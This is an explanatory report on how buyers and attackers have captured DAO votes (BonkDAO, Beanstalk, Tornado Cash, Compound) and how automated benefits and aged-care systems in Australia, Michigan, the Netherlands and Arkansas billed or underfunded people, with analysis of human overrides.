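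Rules that require holders to register tokens before voting can reduce the number of tokens a buyer needs to control a DAO. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran et al., 2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries, using data from 1 September 2025. Of these, 36 had this rule, and in 32 of those 36, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. In Compound, about 19 percent of all tokens were registered, although holders outside the treasury had about 95 percent. A buyer there would need roughly 1.9 million previously unregistered tokens to outvote every registered one, but about 4.7 million for a majority of all tokens held outside the treasury.

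Reading proposals also takes time, and a small holder has little to gain from it. A member with 0.001% of all BONK had a stake of about $200 in the $20 million that disappeared. Voting directly on a blockchain costs a fee too, which weighs most heavily on small holders.

Concentrated voting power does not prove abuse. *Governance Risks in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (Plöschberger, Buller and Ballandies, 2026) cites a study of Compound, Uniswap and ENS by Fritsch and others, which found that the most powerful voters rarely overrode the preference of the other voters. Large holders can also defend a DAO, since they have the most to lose and need to coordinate with fewer people. A handful of large holders with slightly more than 1 percent of BONK between them could have voted down proposal 76.

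Some DAOs try to limit large holders through quadratic voting, which counts the square root of each wallet's tokens. A holder with 10,000 tokens in one wallet gets 100 votes. But if that person puts one token in each of 10,000 wallets, they get 10,000 votes, the same as if every token counted as one vote. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) analyzes such splitting under several voting rules. The main cost of splitting is the fees for setting up wallets, so quadratic voting gives little protection unless the DAO can tell which wallets belong to the same person.

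### Other ways to get the votes

An attacker can also borrow votes for a few seconds. A flash loan is a loan that the borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction is cancelled, so the lender does not need collateral. In April 2022 someone used flash loans worth about $1 billion against Beanstalk, which issued a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value. Ric Shreves' *Governance Exploits in Disguise* explains the steps:

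1. The attacker submitted a proposal in advance, disguised as a donation to Ukraine.
2. The attacker borrowed the money and exchanged it for about 79 percent of the votes.
3. Beanstalk had an emergency procedure that skipped the usual delay if a large enough majority approved, so the proposal took effect at once.
4. The attacker took the money, repaid the loans and kept about $80 million. Beanstalk's total loss was about $182 million.

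The borrower repaid the money within seconds, so the votes cost little more than the loan fees. Large DAOs now commonly require people to hold their tokens for some time before voting, which blocks this method but doesn't stop a buyer who is willing to wait two days.

In May 2023, an attacker took control of the DAO that runs Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, without buying a majority of the votes. The attacker submitted a proposal that looked nearly identical to one the members had approved before, and they approved it too. Their approval applied to whatever program was stored at a particular address, so the attacker could replace the program after the vote. The replacement, which members had not seen when they voted, gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, more than all the genuine votes combined.

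An organized group can win a DAO vote openly. In July 2024 a trader known as Humpy and his allies passed a proposal to put about 499,000 of Compound's tokens, worth $24 million, into an investment product they controlled. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran et al., 2026) describes a campaign of three proposals, backed by more than 680,000 tokens and helped by votes cast late. Those tokens were about 6.8 percent of Compound's supply, so a group with less than the famous 7.65 percent won a contested vote. The two sides negotiated a truce before any money moved, and Compound later gave someone the power to veto proposals. The delay that had held up Compound's repair in 2021 probably helped here by leaving time to negotiate.

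EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* reports that a last-minute ballot also preceded the movement of about $1 million in collateral in October 2026. Opponents who see a running tally may not vote if they seem to be winning, and late votes leave them no time to respond. Coordinated groups are also hard to spot in advance, because a count of wallets treats allies as independent voters. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) therefore proposes measuring decentralization by blocs of voters who act together.

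AMBCrypto's *Governance takeover lets attacker mint 10B TOP tokens in $1.5m exploit* describes how an attacker took over the TOP token's DAO in 2026 by buying more than half the token supply, then creating a proposal, voting for it and carrying it out in a single transaction. The proposal created 10 billion new tokens, which the attacker sold for 944 ether, worth about $1.58 million. The attacker had started with 662 ether. If all of it went on votes, the profit was at most about 282 ether, a much smaller profit relative to the money spent than at BonkDAO. But the attacker could not lose the vote, and nobody else could see the proposal before it took effect.

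People who hold tokens for others can also vote with them. After the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind the Steem network in 2020, several exchanges helped him take control of the network by voting with deposited tokens without the customers' consent. Many users then left for a copy of the network called Hive.

Attempts to buy control often fail. In their study of governance power, Pahari and colleagues count 28 past attacks on DAOs. Ten of these relied on acquiring tokens, and five of those ten failed. Voters at another project, Reserve, had rejected a proposal much like BonkDAO's months earlier.

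### Theft or takeover?

BonkDAO says it was the victim of a "malicious governance proposal", but others think it simply lost a vote. *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?* (Castro, 2026) collects the main positions. Phil Fogel, co-founder of a financial risk company, calls the event "a hostile takeover of an entity trading below its liquidation value". Gabriel Shapiro, a crypto lawyer, argues that the attacker's voting power was easier to justify than much of the voting power in the industry, because the attacker bought it on the open market while many insiders simply received theirs.

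Shapiro's point is fair when applied to how the attacker got the votes, but Fogel's comparison does not fit the numbers. All BONK was worth about $400 million, some twenty times what the attacker took, so BonkDAO was not trading below the value of its treasury, but the quorum was cheap to reach. A corporate raider normally has to buy a majority of the shares, and even then cannot lawfully pay the company's cash to himself and leave the other shareholders with nothing. Patrick Quinn, a lawyer who specializes in blockchain, told Castro that corporate law "would almost certainly invalidate such a transaction".

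Those rules may not apply to a DAO. Quinn explains that a claim of self-dealing would require proof that the attacker owed the other members a duty of loyalty, which is harder to show if the DAO never adopted a corporate structure. He also suggests claims for fraud, theft or unjust enrichment (keeping gains obtained unfairly). Members might also sue developers who knowingly left out basic protections.

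A fraud claim might be stronger here than it was against Eisenberg, who was acquitted partly because there was no false statement. Proposal 76 had a written description, and Rekt reports that yes voters never received the promised rewards. But the attacker supplied nearly all of the yes votes, so the promise is very unlikely to have decided the vote. A prosecutor would probably have to argue instead that the description kept opponents from looking closely, and the defense would answer that the transfer was publicly visible for six days.

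The best argument for treating the result as lawful is that people who bought BONK accepted a system in which votes could spend the treasury. But accepting that system doesn't mean they agreed to let one voter take the money for private use. Members of a club who let a majority spend its funds would not usually think they had agreed to let one member pocket them. "Abuse of voting power" seems a more accurate description than "takeover", even though the votes were valid under the program's rules. When Rekt published its account in July 2026, nobody had been charged and no funds had been frozen.

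## How did automated benefits systems bill people for debts they did not owe?

In Australia and Michigan, software estimated when people had earned their income and penalized those who did not prove the estimate wrong. In the Netherlands, software helped choose which parents to check, and officials made parents repay whole years of childcare support over small gaps in their paperwork. BONK holders who disliked the voting rules could sell their tokens, but people who need a benefit to pay the rent cannot apply for it at another office.

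### How Robodebt calculated a debt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a program popularly known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. People on unemployment, student and parenting payments tell Centrelink, the national benefits office, what they earn each fortnight, and Centrelink reduces the payment as earnings rise. Employers separately report earnings to the tax office, often as one total for the year. A mismatch between the two records can mean that someone hid earnings, but it can also be innocent.

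Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if that did not settle the matter, asked employers for more exact figures. This was far too slow for a government that wanted to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three tax years. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later described the replacement in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023):

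1. Software compared the employer's figure with the earnings the recipient had declared.
2. If they differed, the department wrote to the recipient and asked for an explanation online.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year.
4. The software recalculated the benefit for each fortnight from this average and treated any excess as a debt, usually with a 10 percent penalty.
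5. The department took the money out of current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

Suppose someone earns A$1,500 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits. Benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (the real rates were more complicated). The person truthfully declares no earnings while on benefits and receives the full payment. Their earnings for the year total A$19,500, an average of A$750 a fortnight over all 26 fortnights.

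| | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,500 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$750 | A$750 |
| Correct cut in benefits | None claimed | A$0 |
| Cut the software calculates | None claimed | A$325 |

The A$325 is half of A$650, the amount by which the average exceeds A$100. Over 13 fortnights, someone who owes nothing receives a bill for A$4,225, or A$4,647.50 with the penalty.

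A second person might earn A$750 every fortnight and hide it while claiming benefits for half the year. This person's annual total would also be A$19,500, but they would actually owe the A$4,225. No calculation based only on the annual total can distinguish these two people, because the total doesn't show when the money came in.

Deanna Amato, whose 2019 court case made the government admit that the method was unlawful, was in a very similar position to the first person. She had worked full time for six months and then stopped to study on a student payment. Her account appears in an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who analyzed the benefit records for the Royal Commission. The analysis found that almost no recipients earned steady wages. Averaging might have been a tolerable shortcut if most had. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments had a stable income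 over the year, as did about 5 percent of those on the main unemployment payment and 5 to 10 percent of those on parenting payments. For more than 80 percent of the people whose income varied, fortnightly income sometimes differed from their average by more than A$200.

### The burden of proof

The program's defenders could reasonably point out that recipients had a duty to report their earnings, knew better than any official when they had worked, and had a chance to explain before the department raised a debt. Ministers and officials later argued that averaging was only a last resort for people who had not taken that chance.

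Many people never had a chance to respond, because the department wrote to the addresses it had on file, although the benefits could be five years old and people had moved. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. The Royal Commission concluded that officials could have foreseen from this that most cases would end in income averaging. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 recipients, had debts calculated that way.

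Those who did receive the letter had to find payslips from years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Other recipients logged on and confirmed a correct annual total, with no warning that the software would then average it. The designers had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. The debt notices didn't explain how the software had calculated the amount, so recipients who wanted to appeal first had to work out what to challenge.

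### An unlawful scheme and its cost

Australia's Social Security Act bases each payment on what a person actually earned in that fortnight. Government lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging income might conflict with this, and in February 2015 officials told ministers the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed.

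The scheme began that year and grew to 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the scheme continued. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that an averaged figure could not prove a debt without evidence of a steady income. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November, and a court declaration in Amato's case settled the legal point.

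Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission's figures are slightly lower, at A$746 million repaid to recipients and A$1.751 billion written off. The government statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Prime Minister of Australia) gives a higher count of "more than 500,000 victims". The court's number is the safest count of people affected by averaging, because it covers those against whom the government raised such a debt.

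Some of the people billed did owe money. The settlement includes a group whose debts officials recalculated without averaging and found to be at least as large as the sum collected. The government had no lawful evidence for its original claims against them either. The A$1.763 billion is therefore the amount it claimed unlawfully, not the amount it overcharged.

In 2020 the government promised to refund the money it had collected and cancel the debts still outstanding. A class action settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and two members of the class sought to appeal, arguing that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June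 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, A$60 million to administer the payments and A$13.5 million in legal costs. Because the parties settled, no court has tried the allegations against the officials.

About 125,000 people had registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). People the government collected money from can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving a loss. Those who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The first individually assessed payments should follow in mid-2028, more than eight years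 after averaging stopped.

The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through that scheme. The New Daily puts Robodebt's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It described families who received demands at Christmas and young people driven to despair, and recounted a report of a young man's suicide within months of the national launch. Justice Beach writes that there are many documented deaths connected to a robodebt. The second settlement therefore also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a robodebt contributed to that death.

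### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, the Unemployment Insurance Agency in the US state of Michigan switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Until August 2015, the system could issue fraud findings against people without any human review.

Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeal, explains that the software used logic trees, which are fixed chains of yes-or-no questions. The software made a fraud finding if a claimant did not return a questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers. But fraud requires intent, and a claimant who does not return a form may have moved house.

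MiDAS also lacked many of the records it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted Detroit Free Press investigation, reports that information from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe did not transfer properly and that MiDAS could not read scanned documents. When Nathan Gazza faxed in a form, it went into a separate filing system and MiDAS never processed it. The agency denied Robert Kester benefits because he truthfully reported that he had quit his job, but MiDAS later accused him of fraud.

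In another case, the system paid Gregory Saltzman for months even though he had not met the requirement to register for work. The agency then accused him of fraud for taking the money. The judge who overturned the finding called the agency's evidence "laughable, were it not such a serious matter", because failing to register does not improve anyone's chance of getting benefits.

Michigan charged a fraud penalty of four times the supposed overpayment, the highest in the United States. The agency took money from wages and tax refunds, and some people faced criminal charges. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the penalties and interest paid into the agency's fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

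### What the 93 percent error rate measures

The best-known figure about MiDAS, its 93 percent error rate, comes from the agency's first review, in 2016. In that review, the agency re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

The agency then completed a larger review, covering 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates the cases by who had made the decision:

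| Who decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| An investigator, after a referral by the computer | 22,589 | 44 percent |

The 85 percent figure is the better estimate for automatic decisions because it covers many more of them. Both reviews measured whether the fraud finding was justified, not whether the person owed money. In most of the reversed cases, the agency decided that the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat, so they still owed the overpayment but not the penalty of four times that amount.

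Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found only 8 percent of fraud findings were upheld on appeal. An error rate based on appeals would be less reliable than one from the agency's later review, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The review covered people who had not appealed, although the agency was checking its own work.

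Staff involvement seems to have helped, but 44 percent is still a terrible error rate. The comparison is also imperfect, since the computer presumably sent investigators a different mix of cases from the ones it decided alone. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report written when the agency had rechecked about half of the staff cases, gives one reason for the investigators' errors. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter and concluded that the person had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. This was Robodebt's mistake over a shorter period, made by staff as well as software. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

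The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and made that change binding in a 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit. After the larger review, it began refunding $20.8 million. In January 2024, a judge approved a $20 million settlement of a separate class action (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

Most of those affected got nothing from the class action. The agency had initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the state had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015. Someone whose tax refund the state had seized in 2014 was excluded, even if MiDAS had made the same mistake. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that the ruling left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed a claim.

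### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. During the 2010s it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded sums they could not pay, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The bills were so large because of a rule about repayment, which was separate from the discriminatory model behind the common description of the affair as the work of a racist algorithm.

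The model scored applications by their risk of error or fraud. For several years, one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why they had scored high. The model therefore influenced who had to produce contracts, invoices and bank statements, but it did not calculate what anyone owed. Investigators also stopped payments to all the clients of childcare agencies they suspected, so a family could lose its payments without a high score.

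The repayment rule applied once an official found something missing. For years, the tax authority took the law to mean that parents had no right to any allowance if they could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the allowance covers 80 percent, and the parents can prove they paid only €1,500 of their €2,000 share. Under a proportional rule, the allowance would be 80 percent of the €9,500 paid, or €7,600, and the parents would repay €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to repay the full €8,000.

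The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld this reading until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed a proportional calculation. The statute was strict, but the reversal suggests that part of the harshness came from how officials and judges had interpreted it.

The government's later test for compensation also focuses on how officials behaved. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the junior finance minister responsible for redress, lists five signs that officials were biased against a parent. They include stopping the allowance without looking at the individual case, not asking for missing documents, and refusing or cutting the allowance over the slightest irregularity, all of which an official could have done without a computer.

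By the end of 2025, the government had recognized 43,753 parents as victims and spent about €6.9 billion on redress, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of written answers to parliament. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion in all. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400, before any compensation for further damage.

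Deciding who qualifies for compensation has been slow and has led to new errors. Of the recognized victims, 14,805 had failed a quick first check and qualified only after a fuller one. Courts had set the redress agency 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it had missed 14,083 of them. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The minister rejects this claim because the mailing records it relies on show that a standard letter was sent but not how the parent responded. She also refuses to reopen the cases, so the true number will probably remain unknown.

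The government wants to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October that the government was likely to miss this target and that each year of delay would cost about €200 million.

### Which faults could better software have fixed?

The missing records in Michigan were an ordinary engineering failure. A system that could read faxes and old files would have found Kester's statement that he had quit. Testing the system on cases that staff had already decided would probably have exposed the problem before the state used it to accuse anyone.

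By averaging, the software used the annual total, which was easy to measure, as a false proxy for each fortnight's earnings, which were what mattered. A better program could have recognized that dates were missing and passed the case to a person, or used payroll records for each pay period if employers supplied them, though it could not have worked out the missing dates itself. Australian officials had made a similar check by hand before 2015. The obstacle to keeping it was the expected savings, which depended on removing staff from the process.

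Robodebt's central rule, which averaged people's income, was unlawful, and no programmer could have repaired it. The scheme also had many ordinary bugs, such as counting the same earnings twice when an employer's name was written in two different ways, but fixing them would not have stopped the unlawful bills. Somebody had to refuse to build it, or Parliament had to change the law. Publishing the method would have made a refusal more likely. The expert who analyzed the records for the Royal Commission had written about averaging in 2017, and recalls thinking that Centrelink "couldn't possibly have done that". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make the rules behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine.

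Developers could have made the Dutch checks fairer by removing nationality from the selection model and then checking whether it still singled out immigrants through related facts, such as where they lived. They could also have replaced the model with a random draw. With either change, a family with €500 of missing receipts would still have received a bill for €8,000. Until October 2019, even a program with no errors would have calculated that amount, which only the legislature, the courts or the officials applying the rule could change.

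## What happens when staff may not overrule the algorithm?

When staff may not overrule the algorithm, an error they can see still takes effect, and the person affected has to get it corrected afterwards. Australian home care has worked this way since 1 November 2025. An algorithm places each older person at one of eight funding levels, worth from roughly A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. The trained assessor, who may have spent three hours with that person, cannot choose a different level. Unlike with Robodebt, no court has found the rules behind the algorithm unlawful, so the dispute is mainly about whether rules alone should decide a person's funding level.

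### How the tool sets a funding level

The Integrated Assessment Tool is a long questionnaire with algorithms attached. An assessor visits or phones the older person, asks about health, mobility and home life, and enters the answers. The assessor can also use any of 11 standard clinical tests, which cover things like memory, continence and depression. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law, the algorithm then works through three layers:

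1. It rates what the person is able to do.
2. It considers how well the person's current help meets their needs.
3. It takes account of "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar ratings. This layer uses regression equations, formulas that estimate from data how much each factor should count.

The result is one of the eight levels, a place in a separate program for basic help, or a finding that the person does not qualify. A second algorithm decides how urgently the person needs care, which affects how long they wait.

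Assessors can also type notes in their own words. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a report on a 2026 Senate hearing, explains that these notes help the assessor write a support plan but do not enter the algorithm. A fact that fits only in the notes therefore can't change the funding.

The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the equations in the third. In October 2025, an official wrote in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The department did not publish information about the algorithm until a year later.

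### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the tool in its first trial in 2022, when they practised on actors playing older people. A larger trial in 2023 collected 22,002 real assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed those data and advised that a system of this kind should run for a while without directly affecting anyone's funding. It did not examine whether the tool was good enough to replace a human decision-maker, because it considered that outside its task.

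Officials told the Senate hearing that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget. Assessors apparently did not know this. A May 2025 guide still allowed them to adjust the tool's results, and the software had buttons for doing so (HelloCare, 2025).

On 31 October 2025, the day before the new system began, the department released a revised manual. Assessors could still use the override to recommend residential care or certain short-term programs, but they could no longer use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4. In its talking points, the department called this a clarification based on legal advice and said it would monitor how often assessors used the override.

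The law still gives the decision to a person, the assessment delegate. When Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate actually decides, an official replied that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers describe the applicant accurately. But the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* lists these funding decisions as automated.

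### Old categories and new cases

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky explained why front-line staff such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers have so much discretion. Their rules are too vague and too numerous to settle every case, and the workers never have enough time or money, so their everyday choices become the policy that the public experiences. Lipsky also described how they ration help by making people wait, and rely on stereotypes to get through their caseloads.

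Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein compared human officials with software in *Street-Level Algorithms* (2019). An official who meets an unfamiliar case can think about what a rule is for and adjust its boundaries before deciding. An algorithm applies the boundaries it already has. Its makers can change them only after somebody recognizes that a result was wrong, and some makers never change them. Any correction comes too late for the first person affected.

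Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that Pocock described a man with severely impaired sight who could reach the toilet because he knew the layout of his house. The algorithm treated him as mobile and continent and put him at level 2, although he could not see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking. Pocock said any experienced clinician would have chosen level 4. The man's daughter moved in and used up her long service leave while he waited for a new assessment.

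The Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent official who monitors the system, thinks the problem is wider. The Inspector-General's submission, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), argues that the algorithm initially gives too much weight to physical ability. Someone with dementia may be physically able to shower but unable to do it safely alone, and the algorithm can steer that person towards a low level before taking into account their memory or judgment. The submission relies partly on media coverage and anecdotes, so it does not show how common such results are.

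Data from the 2023 trial give some reason to worry about these conditions. Fewer than 3 percent of participants took the tests for incontinence or depression, which Taylor Fry thought was probably because few people met the criteria for them. Assessors also rarely used the memory and thinking tests until the department reminded them halfway through. Whatever the reason, small samples make it harder to estimate how much a condition should count. The department later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25 to revise the algorithm, which may have helped.

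Cases of motor neurone disease illustrate the delay that Alkhatib and Bernstein describe. The disease can progress very quickly, but the tool repeatedly underestimated how urgent these cases were. The government announced a separate priority route for them on 3 June 2026, seven months after the system started.

Banning overrides also removes an obvious way to find such errors. If assessors could replace results and had to record why, the department would soon see which conditions the algorithm handled badly. At the Senate hearing, its officials could not say how often delegates had challenged a result.

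### What 989 requests for review show

An older person who disagrees with the result can write to the department within 28 days and ask for a review. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024-25. SBS News also reports 989, dating that figure to March 2026, but gives 178 for 2024-25.

If the March date is right, the requests arrived over about five months, and the monthly rate was 13 or 14 times the old one. If they arrived over the seven months to early June, the rate was about ten times as high. Either way, the usual figure of "nearly six times" understates the increase because it compares part of a year with a full year.

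The department had finalized 606 of the requests by early June, but the published outcomes add up to only 541:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| No published outcome | 65 |
| Total finalized | 606 |

Neither report explains the missing 65. They may belong to a category the department did not mention, or the figures may come from different dates.

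Reviewers changed the result in 59 percent of the 224 cases with a published decision to change or uphold it. The share across all cases could be from 46 to 68 percent, depending on how the missing ones ended. In an earlier count given to the Senate, only 24 of 181 finalized reviews (13 percent) led to a different decision, but the 181 may have included withdrawn and invalid requests.

None of these percentages measures how often the algorithm is wrong. As with Michigan's appeals, people who ask for a review are not a typical sample, and some who don't ask may be too ill or tired to try. A reviewer may also have changed a result because the assessor entered something incorrectly. Reviewers probably have to follow the same rules as assessors, so a person whose answers were all correct may have had little to gain from asking.

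### Arkansas's home-care hours

Individual reviews are also a poor way to find a mistake in the software itself, because each reviewer sees only one person's result. In the US state of Arkansas, only a lawsuit revealed such mistakes.

In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home help disabled people received. Nurses had previously used their own judgment. Now they asked more than 280 questions, and the software used some of the answers to put each person in a group with a fixed number of hours. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018) describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. Her help fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

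One question was about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for a person whose foot had been amputated. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who represented people whose hours had been cut, also found that a person's score could vary widely between assessments even when their health had not changed.

The lawsuit exposed two more errors. The company that installed the software had used a version that did not properly account for diabetes. The software also mishandled cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people, in most cases by reducing their hours. Neither the nurses nor the people they assessed could have found these errors from a single result.

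The courts ruled against the state largely on procedure. A federal judge found in 2016 that the state's notices did not adequately explain the cuts. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary block on the system in 2017, and in May 2018 a state judge barred its use because the state had not properly told the public about the change. These rulings protected the people who had lost hours, but they did not set a standard for accuracy, so a state that gave proper notice could still have used an inaccurate algorithm.

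### The case against an override

Australia's old system gave people with similar needs very different amounts of help. Greg Pugh, a senior department official, told the Senate that the outcome could depend on where a person lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20 to 25 percent of approved packages were at the highest of the four levels, but in some jurisdictions the figure was as high as 60 percent. People had also built up A$4 billion in unspent funding.

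These figures do not prove that assessors were too generous, because applicants in one area may be older or sicker than those in another, and money can go unspent when no care worker is available. But research elsewhere makes Pugh's explanation believable. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) estimated in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* that the result could depend on the examiner for about 23 percent of applicants for US disability benefits. Decision-makers can differ more in other fields. *Refugee Roulette* (2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another in the same court granted it to 88 percent.

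An algorithm gives the same funding for the same answers, but people supply those answers, and two assessors may rate the same person differently. About 24 percent of assessments take place by phone, where the assessor cannot watch someone get out of a chair. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate, and that the errors compound when the tool combines the tests.

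Assessors who can't change the result may also be tempted to change the answers. An assessor who thinks level 2 is too low could rate the person's mobility slightly worse than it is, which would be hard to distinguish from an honest rating. There is no public evidence of how often this happens. If it does, assessors still use some discretion despite the ban, but it is hidden.

The government's other concern is the budget. On 31 March 2026, 100,191 people had been assessed and were waiting for a home-care place. The median wait from first application to the start of services was 347 days. If assessors raise one person's funding and the total stays the same, somebody else gets less or waits longer. In *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio Perth* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026), the aged care minister, Sam Rae, described an override as letting assessors change the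 rules "to suit the person in front of them".

Rae also said that an override would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) calls these claims unsubstantiated. An override would cost that much only if assessors raised a great many people's levels. That would support the government's fears about spending, but it would also mean that trained assessors often think the algorithm gives people too little.

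Underfunding home care can also raise public spending if it pushes people into residential care too early. The Inspector-General puts the public cost of residential care at about A$123,000 per person a year, compared with A$30,000 for care at home. On these figures, each person who enters residential care too early costs an extra A$93,000 a year, enough to care for about three people at home. The real saving from keeping someone at home is probably smaller, because people in residential care are usually frailer.

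A person can support both standard rules and overrides. Hal Swerissen, an emeritus professor of public health, told SBS News that he welcomed standardized assessments, but he thought the algorithm would inevitably make some mistakes and that assessors should be able to override it when they believed it had. That seems a stronger position than forbidding overrides. People with the same answers would still usually get the same result, and the department could check the exceptions for signs that some assessors were too generous.

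### The inquiries of 2026

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. Its main finding, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), was that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry. The first was that departments should publish the rules behind automated decisions, explain those decisions in plain language and let people challenge them. The second was to create a body to oversee such systems.

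The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October, twenty days before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether the information would let independent specialists recalculate a person's result.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often people received the wrong one. At a Senate hearing in June, the department's secretary could not confirm that independent clinicians had checked the final algorithm's results. He pointed instead to the trials and to checks at each stage of development. A fairly simple direct test would be to have several clinicians assess the same people without seeing the algorithm's results. This would show how often the clinicians disagreed with the algorithm and with each other.

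The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. A Senate committee later called for similar powers in an interim report in November. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays and for pushing people into hospital or residential care too soon, but cautions that an override would not fix the scoring.

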